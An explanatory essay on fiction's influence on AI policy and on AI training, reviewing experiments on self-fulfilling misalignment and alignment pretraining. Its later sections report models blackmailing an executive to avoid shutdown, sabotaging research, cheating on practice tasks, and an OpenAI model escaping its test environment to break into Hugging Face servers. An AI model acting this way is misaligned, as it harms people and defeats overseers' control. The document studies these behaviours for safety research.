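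The film's warning came from Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the Air Force. In 1967 he had written that anyone who got into one part of a computer network could roam through the rest. Lasker and Parkes asked him in 1980 whether a teenager could reach a military computer by telephone. According to Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, Ware had helped design NORAD's software and knew that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a connection open. Vessey could answer Reagan within a week because his staff asked Donald Latham, a former NSA analyst and a friend of Ware's. Latham knew that the NSA was already breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and that other countries could do the same to the United States.

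So Ware's warning reached the president through the film, after officials had neglected it for 16 years. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls this the "WarGames Effect". Scientists advise on frightening films partly because they hope audiences will take their subject more seriously.

Now I Know's *How Matthew Broderick Helped Shape American Computer Law* recounts that Congress also used the film, opening a 1983 hearing with the scene in which David changes his school grades, and that a congressman vouched for its realism. The first federal law against hacking followed in 1984. Here the film may only have illustrated a problem that legislators had already decided to address.

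The structure set up by the directive operated for a while and produced, among other things, the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986). But many in Congress did not want a spy agency to oversee civilian computers, and Representative Jack Brooks sponsored a law that took that power away from the agency. Kaplan writes that the issue then disappeared from high-level politics for about a dozen years.

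These measures addressed people breaking into computers by telephone, as the film's teenager does, rather than a machine like WOPR taking over the missiles, although the commander of NORAD had told the screenwriters that he liked their message about keeping humans involved. Weinberg denies that any film changed Reagan's views on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, which he says Reagan had formed long before. The best-documented case of a film about a dangerous computer influencing policy therefore concerns network security, and offers little support for the idea that such films make governments act on rogue AI.

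### Biden and the Entity

In 2023 President Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning*, a film about a dangerous computer, at Camp David. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and later said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order*).

Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the film's AI, the Entity, had "helped inspire" the executive order that Biden signed on 30 October. Reed had made a weaker claim. He implied that Biden was already worried about AI before he saw the film, and the dates support him. In June, a month before the film opened, Biden told campaigners in San Francisco to take as long as they needed to explain the risks. His cabinet and his science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings. Reed also described the president's reaction to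 fake pictures of himself and his dog, and to software that can imitate a voice from a three-second recording. Boak and O'Brien connect these fakes directly with the order's guidance on labelling AI-generated material.

The order's best-known requirement made large developers share their safety tests with the government. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) puts it first in its summary. Nobody has traced this or any other provision to the film. Reed is a good witness to what Biden watched and how he reacted, but he gave no example of a decision that the film changed. The order would almost certainly have existed without the film. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

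### What AI researchers read

For *What AI researchers read*, Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed 20 AI researchers working in Britain about the books they read for pleasure, and combined the answers with existing evidence. They concluded that literature plays a role in what researchers study, why they choose the field, and how they form communities, explain their work, think about ethics and picture future societies.

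A London School of Economics blog (LSE, 2022) reports that one researcher named Isaac Asimov's robot stories as a key reason for wanting to work on robots that think, as Asimov's heroine Susan Calvin does. It also reports that two communal areas at a major British AI centre are named after Asimov and Iain M. Banks.

Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard called this a pilot study and meant the six areas as a starting point for further research. A study of 20 people can show that such influences exist but not how common they are. It also depends on memory, and a roboticist who loved Asimov at 12 may sincerely believe that the stories led to the career, when an early liking for machines could have led to both. Room names are evidence of what colleagues enjoy, but little evidence of what they build.

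Scholars had done little of this work before. In *AI & SF?*, a message to an online discussion group, McCarty (2022) was still looking for a comprehensive study of AI and science fiction, and repeated the pair's remark that empirical studies had been lacking. Private papers can supplement memory when a scientist has left enough of them. In *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) used the papers of the AI pioneer Herbert Simon to argue that literature influenced his life and work.

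### The Culture in the boardroom

Several heads of AI companies have named Banks's *Culture* novels among their favourites. In the novels, superintelligent Minds run a rich and peaceful civilisation. Elon Musk named two of SpaceX's landing platforms after ships in the books, and in 2018 he called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". Demis Hassabis read the novels as a young games designer and has called them the best optimistic picture of life after human-level AI.

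Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, ended his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" with an example from Banks's *The Player of Games*. In the novel, a citizen of the Culture visits a brutal empire that chooses its ruler through an enormously complicated game. Players' strategies reflect their values, and the visitor beats the emperor. Amodei took this to illustrate that fairness and cooperation can win even in a contest that ruthless people have designed. He may be right, but Banks chose the outcome, and Yudkowsky warned against using fiction as evidence in this way. Amodei also appealed to real history, however. Earlier in the essay, he said he wanted to avoid the "sci-fi" tone that makes people take predictions about AI less seriously.

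These statements are reliable evidence of taste, and perhaps of ambition, but they do not show that a company trained a model differently because of a novel. The admirers also borrow selectively from Banks. He described the Culture as socialist within, and it has no money or companies. The novels don't explain how a society gets from private laboratories competing for investment to benevolent Minds that nobody owns, though that explanation would be the most useful part for the people now running those laboratories.

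In May 2024, on the day OpenAI demonstrated a talking assistant, Sam Altman posted "her", the title of Spike Jonze's film. Scarlett Johansson, who voiced the AI in the film, then revealed that she had turned down an offer to voice the assistant, and complained that one of its voices sounded "eerily similar" to hers. OpenAI replied that it had hired another actress before approaching Johansson, but withdrew the voice. The offer and the post show that Altman had the film in mind. But talking assistants had been on sale for more than a decade, so the film may have influenced how this one sounded more than whether OpenAI built it.

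### "Skynet Day"

"Skynet Day" is a nickname for 22 July 2026. The date is associated with an incident in which an OpenAI model left its test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, another AI company. An Associated Press article published by WTOP calls the name "the new shorthand" but cites nobody else who used it.

The article also compares the breakout to HAL's lip-reading and to the moment in *Jurassic Park* when the velociraptors learn to open a door. It says that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand", but its summary of their plot is slightly wrong. It describes Skynet sending an army of cyborgs back in time, whereas Skynet sends one killer in each of the first two films. Even journalists writing about *The Terminator* seem to draw on a general memory of robot armies.

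Like Skynet, the OpenAI model did something its makers did not expect. But the military gives Skynet control of its missiles, while nobody gave the model access to Hugging Face, so the escape in *Ex Machina* is a closer parallel. Skynet also acts to save itself, and nothing in the article suggests that OpenAI's model was doing so. Logan Graham, who leads the team at Anthropic that tests its models for dangerous abilities, described the incident without referring to a film. He told his colleagues to remember it as "the first true AI safety incident".

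The article quotes only one official referring to the film, General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the American military. He was discussing a different subject in 2016, ten years before the article, when he spoke of "the Terminator conundrum", meaning that machines might be able to decide whom to kill before countries had agreed on any rules. The article also quotes a Reddit user who used the name Skynet for Lavender, an Israeli program that scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. Israel's military says that its analysts check the targets independently.

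The name "Skynet" is therefore used both for a model that did what nobody wanted and for a program that does what an army asks of it. Better containment and testing might prevent the first problem, but the second calls for laws of war. Using the same vivid name for both obscures this difference. The name is also poor evidence of the film's influence on policy, since a general may borrow a widely understood phrase from a film without having got the idea there.

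### Does fiction mislead policymakers?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies, thinks fiction has too much influence. Its article *Policymakers, Don’t Take Your Clues from “Techno-pocalypse” Movies*, written before the 2016 Oscars, proposed a mock award for the best technological apocalypse and nominated *Ex Machina*, *Terminator Genisys* and *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. ITIF complained that 22% of American adults were afraid of AI, a larger share than feared death, and warned that fixating on such scenarios could make it harder to win support for AI research.

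ITIF gives one example of a policymaker citing a film, and it concerns asteroids rather than AI. At a 2013 Senate hearing on threats from space, a senator mentioned *Armageddon*, in which a crew tries to blow up an asteroid before it hits the Earth. An expert witness explained that the United States should not respond that way, so the mistake seems to have done no damage.

Kirby uses the same film to make the opposite point. He says in MEL Magazine that the scientists who advised on *Armageddon* and *Deep Impact* wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" that kept people from taking asteroids seriously, and he credits the films with helping to bring about public hearings. Both accounts can be true, because a film may persuade a politician that a danger deserves attention while giving a hopeless idea of what to do about it. *WarGames* did no such harm, perhaps because Reagan asked a general whether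 the story was plausible before anyone drafted a policy.

Some opponents of AI regulation have since extended ITIF's complaint to proposals for a pause in AI development or a licensing agency. They argue that decades of stories about murderous robots have prejudiced the public, that people would get used to a pause and be reluctant to lift it, and that licences would slow innovation. They conclude that policymakers should correct for the influence of science fiction before they decide.

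The first step is weak, because research on public opinion has not shown that films make people much more afraid of AI. The point about habit is better, but people can equally get used to having no rules. It is also unclear how to correct for good-story bias, since it can distort an estimate of the risk in either direction. The costs of a pause or a licence are worth debating, but they do not depend on films about robots. ITIF's essay also praises *Star Wars* for showing AI as a useful tool, but that film is no better as evidence than *The Terminator*.

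### The Torment Nexus

Charles Stross, the author of *Accelerando*, has almost the opposite complaint, that companies treat science fiction as a plan and miss its warnings. In November 2023 he gave a talk called "We're Sorry We Created the Torment Nexus". The title comes from an online joke by the writer Alex Blechman, in which a technology company proudly announces that it has built the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*.

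Stross argued that men such as Musk and Jeff Bezos grew up on American science fiction and now have enough money to build what they read about. But its writers wrote to entertain and sell stories, and they often repeated one another's assumptions without checking whether the ideas would work. Stross also traced some of the genre's politics to editors such as John W. Campbell, who favoured stories about exceptional men solving problems with technology. Readers who mistake these stories for forecasts also adopt their prejudices.

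Neal Stephenson coined the word "metaverse" in *Snow Crash* (1992), a novel in which people escape from a collapsing America into a virtual world that is also dangerous. In 2021 Facebook changed its name to Meta, and it then lost tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality that few customers wanted. Profit alone explains this less well than it explains most corporate decisions, so the novel may have significantly influenced the company.

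Profit explains the development of AI much better than fiction does. A machine that can do most kinds of work would be worth a fortune to its owner, whether or not the owner had read Banks, and governments want it for military reasons. If corporations are slow AIs, in Stross's view, what a chief executive reads should matter little. The joke also fits the *Culture* novels badly. Banks did not write them as a warning, so a company that produces something terrible while trying to build the Culture will have misjudged the difficulty rather than ignored a warning.

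Warnings can also encourage people to build the thing they fear. Altman wrote to Musk in 2015 that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. They founded OpenAI that year. Hanna in *Friendship Is Optimal* reasons the same way when she builds CelestAI. Altman did not mention fiction in his message, and his argument does not depend on it, but the argument suggests that frightening stories would not necessarily make readers more cautious.

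### Hopeful stories to order

Some companies and foundations have tried to change the stories. In 2025 Google, which wanted alternatives to the usual frightening films about AI, and the talent company Range Media Partners announced AI on Screen. The programme pays for short films about people's relationships with AI and may turn some of them into features. Of the first two films, *Sweetwater* is about a man who returns to his childhood home and meets a hologram of his dead mother, and *Lucid* is about a couple who use a device to share a dream. Both stories have smaller subjects than a robot war or superintelligence, so even if the films succeed, viewers would learn little from them about whether people can keep control of more capable machines.

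Google also sells AI, so it has an obvious reason to prefer friendlier films. Like the Future of Life Institute, which awarded a prize to *Writing Doom*, it has a position on AI and chose which stories to pay for. In neither case does the money make the films dishonest.

The idea is older than the current companies. Stephenson started Project Hieroglyph with Arizona State University in 2011 because he thought science fiction had become too gloomy to inspire engineers, and the project published an anthology in 2014. The Future of Life Institute, though better known for its warnings, ran a contest in 2022 for hopeful descriptions of the year 2045. The rules required entrants to assume that AI as capable as people had existed for at least five years and that there had been no major wars or other global catastrophes. Entrants then had to describe how people lived in that world and how they had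 got there.

No study has measured whether any of these projects changed what the public, officials or engineers think. They might still help narrow the imagination gap that Vicsek and Pinter found among students in Budapest. Other people have commissioned hopeful stories as training text for AI systems.

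## Do stories about hostile AI make AI systems behave badly?

Stories about AI may influence AI systems directly, because companies train language models on huge collections of text that include novels about rebellious machines, plot summaries and online arguments about Skynet. Experiments published in 2026 show that text about AI can change how a model behaves. They don't show how much of the effect comes from fiction, because research papers and news articles also describe misbehaving AI systems.

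### How a model could learn from a villain

In *pretraining*, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. To predict a detective novel well, it has to anticipate what the detective, the murderer and a witness would each do next. In the same way, it learns what characters described as AIs tend to do. *Post-training*, which covers the later stages, trains the model to behave as a helpful and safe assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises one account, by Marks and colleagues, in which pretraining teaches the model to simulate many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant.

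Post-training can't cover every situation. Suppose a company has trained its assistant on millions of polite conversations, but never on a case in which it controls an email account and learns that someone is about to switch it off. The model still has to produce a next word. With little else to guide it, it may imitate what AIs usually do at this point in its training texts, and in many of those texts the AI protects itself, as HAL did.

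A model may learn a behaviour from a description of it, even without seeing an example. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on text stating that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent makes Pangolin. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it replied in German. An essay predicting that AI systems will deceive their makers could lead a model to deceive in the same way.

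*Self-fulfilling misalignment* is the hypothesis that a model behaves badly partly because its training text describes AI systems behaving badly. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, described this hypothesis in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). He has pointed out that the bad behaviour of real models looks suspiciously like what researchers had already described online. The researchers may have predicted the behaviour correctly, they may look only for what they expect, or their writing may have helped to cause it.

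Anthropic reported that during training Claude 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own research, probably because its training data included the published transcripts, which came from experiments rather than novels. Turner still described the problem to Transformer as "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was likely real.

### Four models with different training text

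Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns), far fewer than commercial models have. Each model was trained on roughly 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the models differed only in the text about AI in their training data.

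One model was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on web text from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of extra documents, written by other AI models, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI chose the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's. The documents imitated research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries.

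The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it dilemmas with two possible actions. In one, which they took from a passage in *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the model's own. The misaligned action always offered something that instrumental convergence predicts an AI would seek, such as survival or more resources. The extra documents covered the situations in the 2,671 main questions, but not those in another 1,503 questions, drawn from textbooks, which tested whether the models had learned anything more general.

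| Training text | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions | Main questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. Bad examples raised the main figure by only six points and had no effect on the textbook questions. The experiment therefore provides much stronger evidence that descriptions of well-behaved AI help than that descriptions of villainous AI do harm.

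After post-training, the model with added misaligned examples unexpectedly chose the misaligned action less often than the model with ordinary text, 27% of the time against 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. But when they added the misaligned examples only near the end of pretraining, the models still chose the misaligned action about 45% of the time after post-training. The researchers have no clear explanation for why the same kind of text made the finished model better or worse depending on when it was added.

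The comparison between ordinary and filtered text comes closest to testing the effect of existing stories, but the filter removed much more than stories. It discarded any document that mentioned Skynet or HAL 9000, named an AI company or safety organisation, or used a technical term such as "large language models". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text. From the later training text, it even removed a news report about military ethics that described a robot for finding land mines. The comparison therefore can't show whether removing novels, safety research or news caused the fall from 45% to 31%.

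The 45% figure is also hard to interpret. Each question appeared with its two answers in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would score 50%. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest tendency to choose by position, so some of its misaligned choices may reflect confusion about the format more than any idea of how an AI behaves.

Tice and colleagues could afford only one training run for each kind of text, and they acknowledge that choosing between two written answers is a simple test. Their models were too small to use tools or carry out a plan. A larger model might choose the right answer on the test but act differently when given real access to a company's computers.

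### The blackmail test

The best-known test of that kind is set at a fictional company, Summit Bridge. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's leading model in the spring of 2025, monitored the company's email and learned that an executive named Kyle Johnson was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so equally often, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Anthropic's researchers tested 16 models in such scenarios.

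These percentages don't show how often models blackmail people in actual use, where Anthropic said it had seen no cases. The researchers had given the model a goal, a threat and a secret. The test resembles a thriller partly because they wanted a memorable result. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers".

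*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), whose title borrows a diagnosis of HAL from Clarke's sequel, notes that models blackmailed more often when their written reasoning treated the situation as real. This counts against the idea that they were knowingly playing the villain in a thriller. It doesn't rule out imitation, because a model can follow a familiar plot without recognising it, and a model that suspects a test has a reason to behave well.

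The paper also reports a study by Gomez in which the AI could raise concerns through an independent channel. Across ten models, the blackmail rate fell from about 39% to about 1%. A model's behaviour in the test therefore depends heavily on what other options it has, regardless of the text it was trained on.

### Anthropic's explanation

A year after the test, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for the blackmail. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have rewarded such behaviour by mistake. Training in other skills might have had bad side effects. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

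The researchers concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible for the blackmail. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools, whereas the blackmail test put it in charge of an email account. Misbehaviour also kept falling during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. If the safety rewards had encouraged blackmail, blackmail should have become more common. The experiment used only practice tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it is weaker evidence that training in other skills had no such side effect.

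Other kinds of training can certainly make models behave badly. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code. The model then named Hitler as its favourite historical figure and suggested ways to make money by theft. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst-designed practice tasks it could find. The model learned to cheat, but it still refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers made it look as though someone would grade the answer. Neither set of training tasks included stories, but a model that turns generally villainous may have learned in pretraining what a villain is like.

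Kutasov and colleagues ran a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude. They think that under another name the model departs from the character that safety training gave it, treats the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story", and does what it predicts an AI in such a story would do.

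The effect of the name supports the idea that the model falls back on pretraining, but it can't show which texts are involved. The model might be imitating cornered people who blackmail one another in thrillers and court reports. *Story Imprinting* makes this a serious possibility. After models were fine-tuned (trained further) on stories whose characters were all human, some of the characters' traits appeared in the AI assistant.

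### Stories and advice as training text

Kutasov and colleagues then had an AI write stories about AI systems that followed Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the values and character it wants Claude to have. They trained a model on 14 million tokens of these stories, about as much text as a hundred novels. Misbehaviour fell significantly, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on a larger collection that combined such stories with documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

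Some of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries, handling self-criticism or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and narrated its thoughts. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic doesn't know whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

These experiments show that fiction can improve a model, and that text in the style of pretraining still matters after later training. They don't show that hostile fiction caused the blackmail, because fiction could reduce that behavior even if something else caused it.

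Advice worked better than stories. The researchers had first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resists temptations much like those in the tests. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text.

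The researchers achieved the same improvement with just 3 million tokens of a different kind of conversation, in which a user, not the AI, faced an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get around a rule for a good purpose, and Claude gave thoughtful advice. The quality of the advice was crucial, as misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution.

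The advice also improved Claude's score on a broader assessment. By contrast, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the blackmail test. That model hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved more often in unfamiliar situations than later models did, because learning to pass one test had not taught it enough about why blackmail is wrong.

### What the press got wrong

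The Next Web reported in a headline that Claude had learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI. In its technical report, Anthropic said only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI systems through science fiction. The Next Web also quotes Anthropic's researchers, who believe, but do not claim to have proved, that the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". This is a broader category that includes essays by safety researchers and posts about films as well as novels.

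Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) applied the words "most likely" to the unsafe behaviour itself, whereas Anthropic had applied them to Claude's expectations about AI. The difference matters because a model can accurately predict how a fictional AI would behave and still behave differently, as later versions of Claude do.

Some news coverage also misdescribed the remedy. Anthropic deliberately avoided putting the AI characters in its new stories in the same kinds of predicament as the test, but The Next Web wrote that it had done so. The small improvement from 22% to 15% came from training directly on examples of an AI resisting temptation, but The News International's *Anthropic paper reveals Sci-Fi’s role in AI self-preservation behaviors* credited it to learning from human feedback.

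To find out whether fiction is the cause, researchers would have to train one model without fiction about AI and another without factual writing about it, give both the same post-training, and run the blackmail test on each. Tice and colleagues spent about $35,000 on each of their models, but those models are too small for the blackmail test, and one large enough would cost far more.

### Should developers filter out the villains?

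If hostile stories do harm models, developers could remove them from the training data. Transformer reports that filtering works only if it catches roughly 90% of the problematic text, and that it would have to cover research papers and news as well as fiction. Developers could instead label such stories as bad and train the model not to use them, which might also teach it to recognise similar unlabelled stories.

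Filters can also miss the cause of a problem. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on invented records of an AI using tools. The model then leaked information in about 24% of tests, up from under 5%, and the increase was about as large when the researchers first removed the harmful actions from the records. Interviewed by Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Owain Evans discussed a model trained on someone's preferences in matters such as soup and composers. The model inferred that the preferences were Hitler's and began to identify as him, though even a thorough safety check would have found nothing wrong with the training data.

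Filtering also has a drawback, because a model that has never read about deceptive AI may be worse at recognising deception. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* suggests a compromise of leaving out Skynet and Ellison's AM but keeping the reasoning about instrumental convergence. The essay adds that developers could hardly remove the principles behind that reasoning anyway. There is a stronger case for removing descriptions of the methods researchers use to catch misbehaving models. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, argues that a model that had to work out those methods itself would be more likely to make a mistake and reveal its misbehaviour.

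In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, models trained on examples of aligned AI behavior did about equally well after post-training, whether or not their training data had been filtered.

### Do good examples last?

Some people want stories about well-behaved AI to outnumber those about hostile AI. The *AI 2027* team suggested giving an AI a million such stories, and one organisation received a $5,000 grant to explore a publishing house for AI fiction. In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, Finn (2026) compares today's training to parents telling their toddlers about every bad decision in history and only occasionally about something going right. Finn, who co-edited Project Hieroglyph's anthology of hopeful science fiction, wants models to have a better "imagination diet".

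But Tice and colleagues had little success with more than 5,000 public-domain stories with a kindly AI added, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. The stories were far less effective than short documents about an AI in a high-stakes situation. The documents may have had an advantage because they resembled the test questions, and most of a long story is about other characters and scenery. Anthropic's larger models may also be better at applying a lesson from one situation to another.

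The main criticism from late 2026 concerns how easily later training can undo the lesson. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, mixed with general text. They then gave it 8,192 practice examples in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. When the two conflicted in new cases, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

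The researchers then changed 164 (2%) of the practice examples so that the right answer was the cheapest crew instead of the one the charter required. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, but in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as much as before. A developer who only asked this model about its values would not have noticed the change.

Documents also did not reliably teach rules that the practice examples left out. For two such rules, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. Baines and colleagues also cite a March 2026 OpenAI study in which the effects of such documents tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason at length.

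Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that the benefits survived reinforcement learning and even grew. The findings may be compatible, because Anthropic's practice tasks rewarded the behaviour recommended in the documents, while some of the changed examples in the shipping experiment rewarded the opposite. Companies train commercial models on a huge number of tasks, some of which probably reward cheating by accident. Baines and colleagues concede that AI companies may have better methods than the published ones. Anthropic says that its documents are no substitute for good reinforcement learning and would not stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

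### Should writers change what they write?

A single novel can hardly affect how an AI system behaves. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens of misaligned examples during the main part of pretraining, roughly as much text as 38,000 novels. The main measure of misalignment rose from 45% to 51%, but after post-training the model did better than one trained without the added examples. A famous character has more influence than a single book because thousands of people write about the character, but the author can't withdraw what they have written.

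Developers can filter, label or outweigh a story, and can reverse that decision if later experiments give different results. Writers who gave up frightening stories would deprive human readers of the warnings in them to prevent an effect that nobody has measured. Cheerful stories about AI are also hard to write well, and *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* predicts that many will be naive because a realistic good future is hard to imagine.

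A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article thought that researchers had misunderstood the problem. The writer argued that, because of instrumental convergence, a sufficiently intelligent machine would resist being switched off even if it had never read a story. If that is right, better stories would help only with models that imitate what they read, not with a model that plans well enough to find its own reasons to resist. Today's models may do some imitating and some planning.

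Writers who want to help can still include the danger. Many of the documents that worked best for Tice and colleagues describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, and Anthropic's stories explain such decisions from the AI's point of view. Such a story needs a real temptation, so it can still have a plot.
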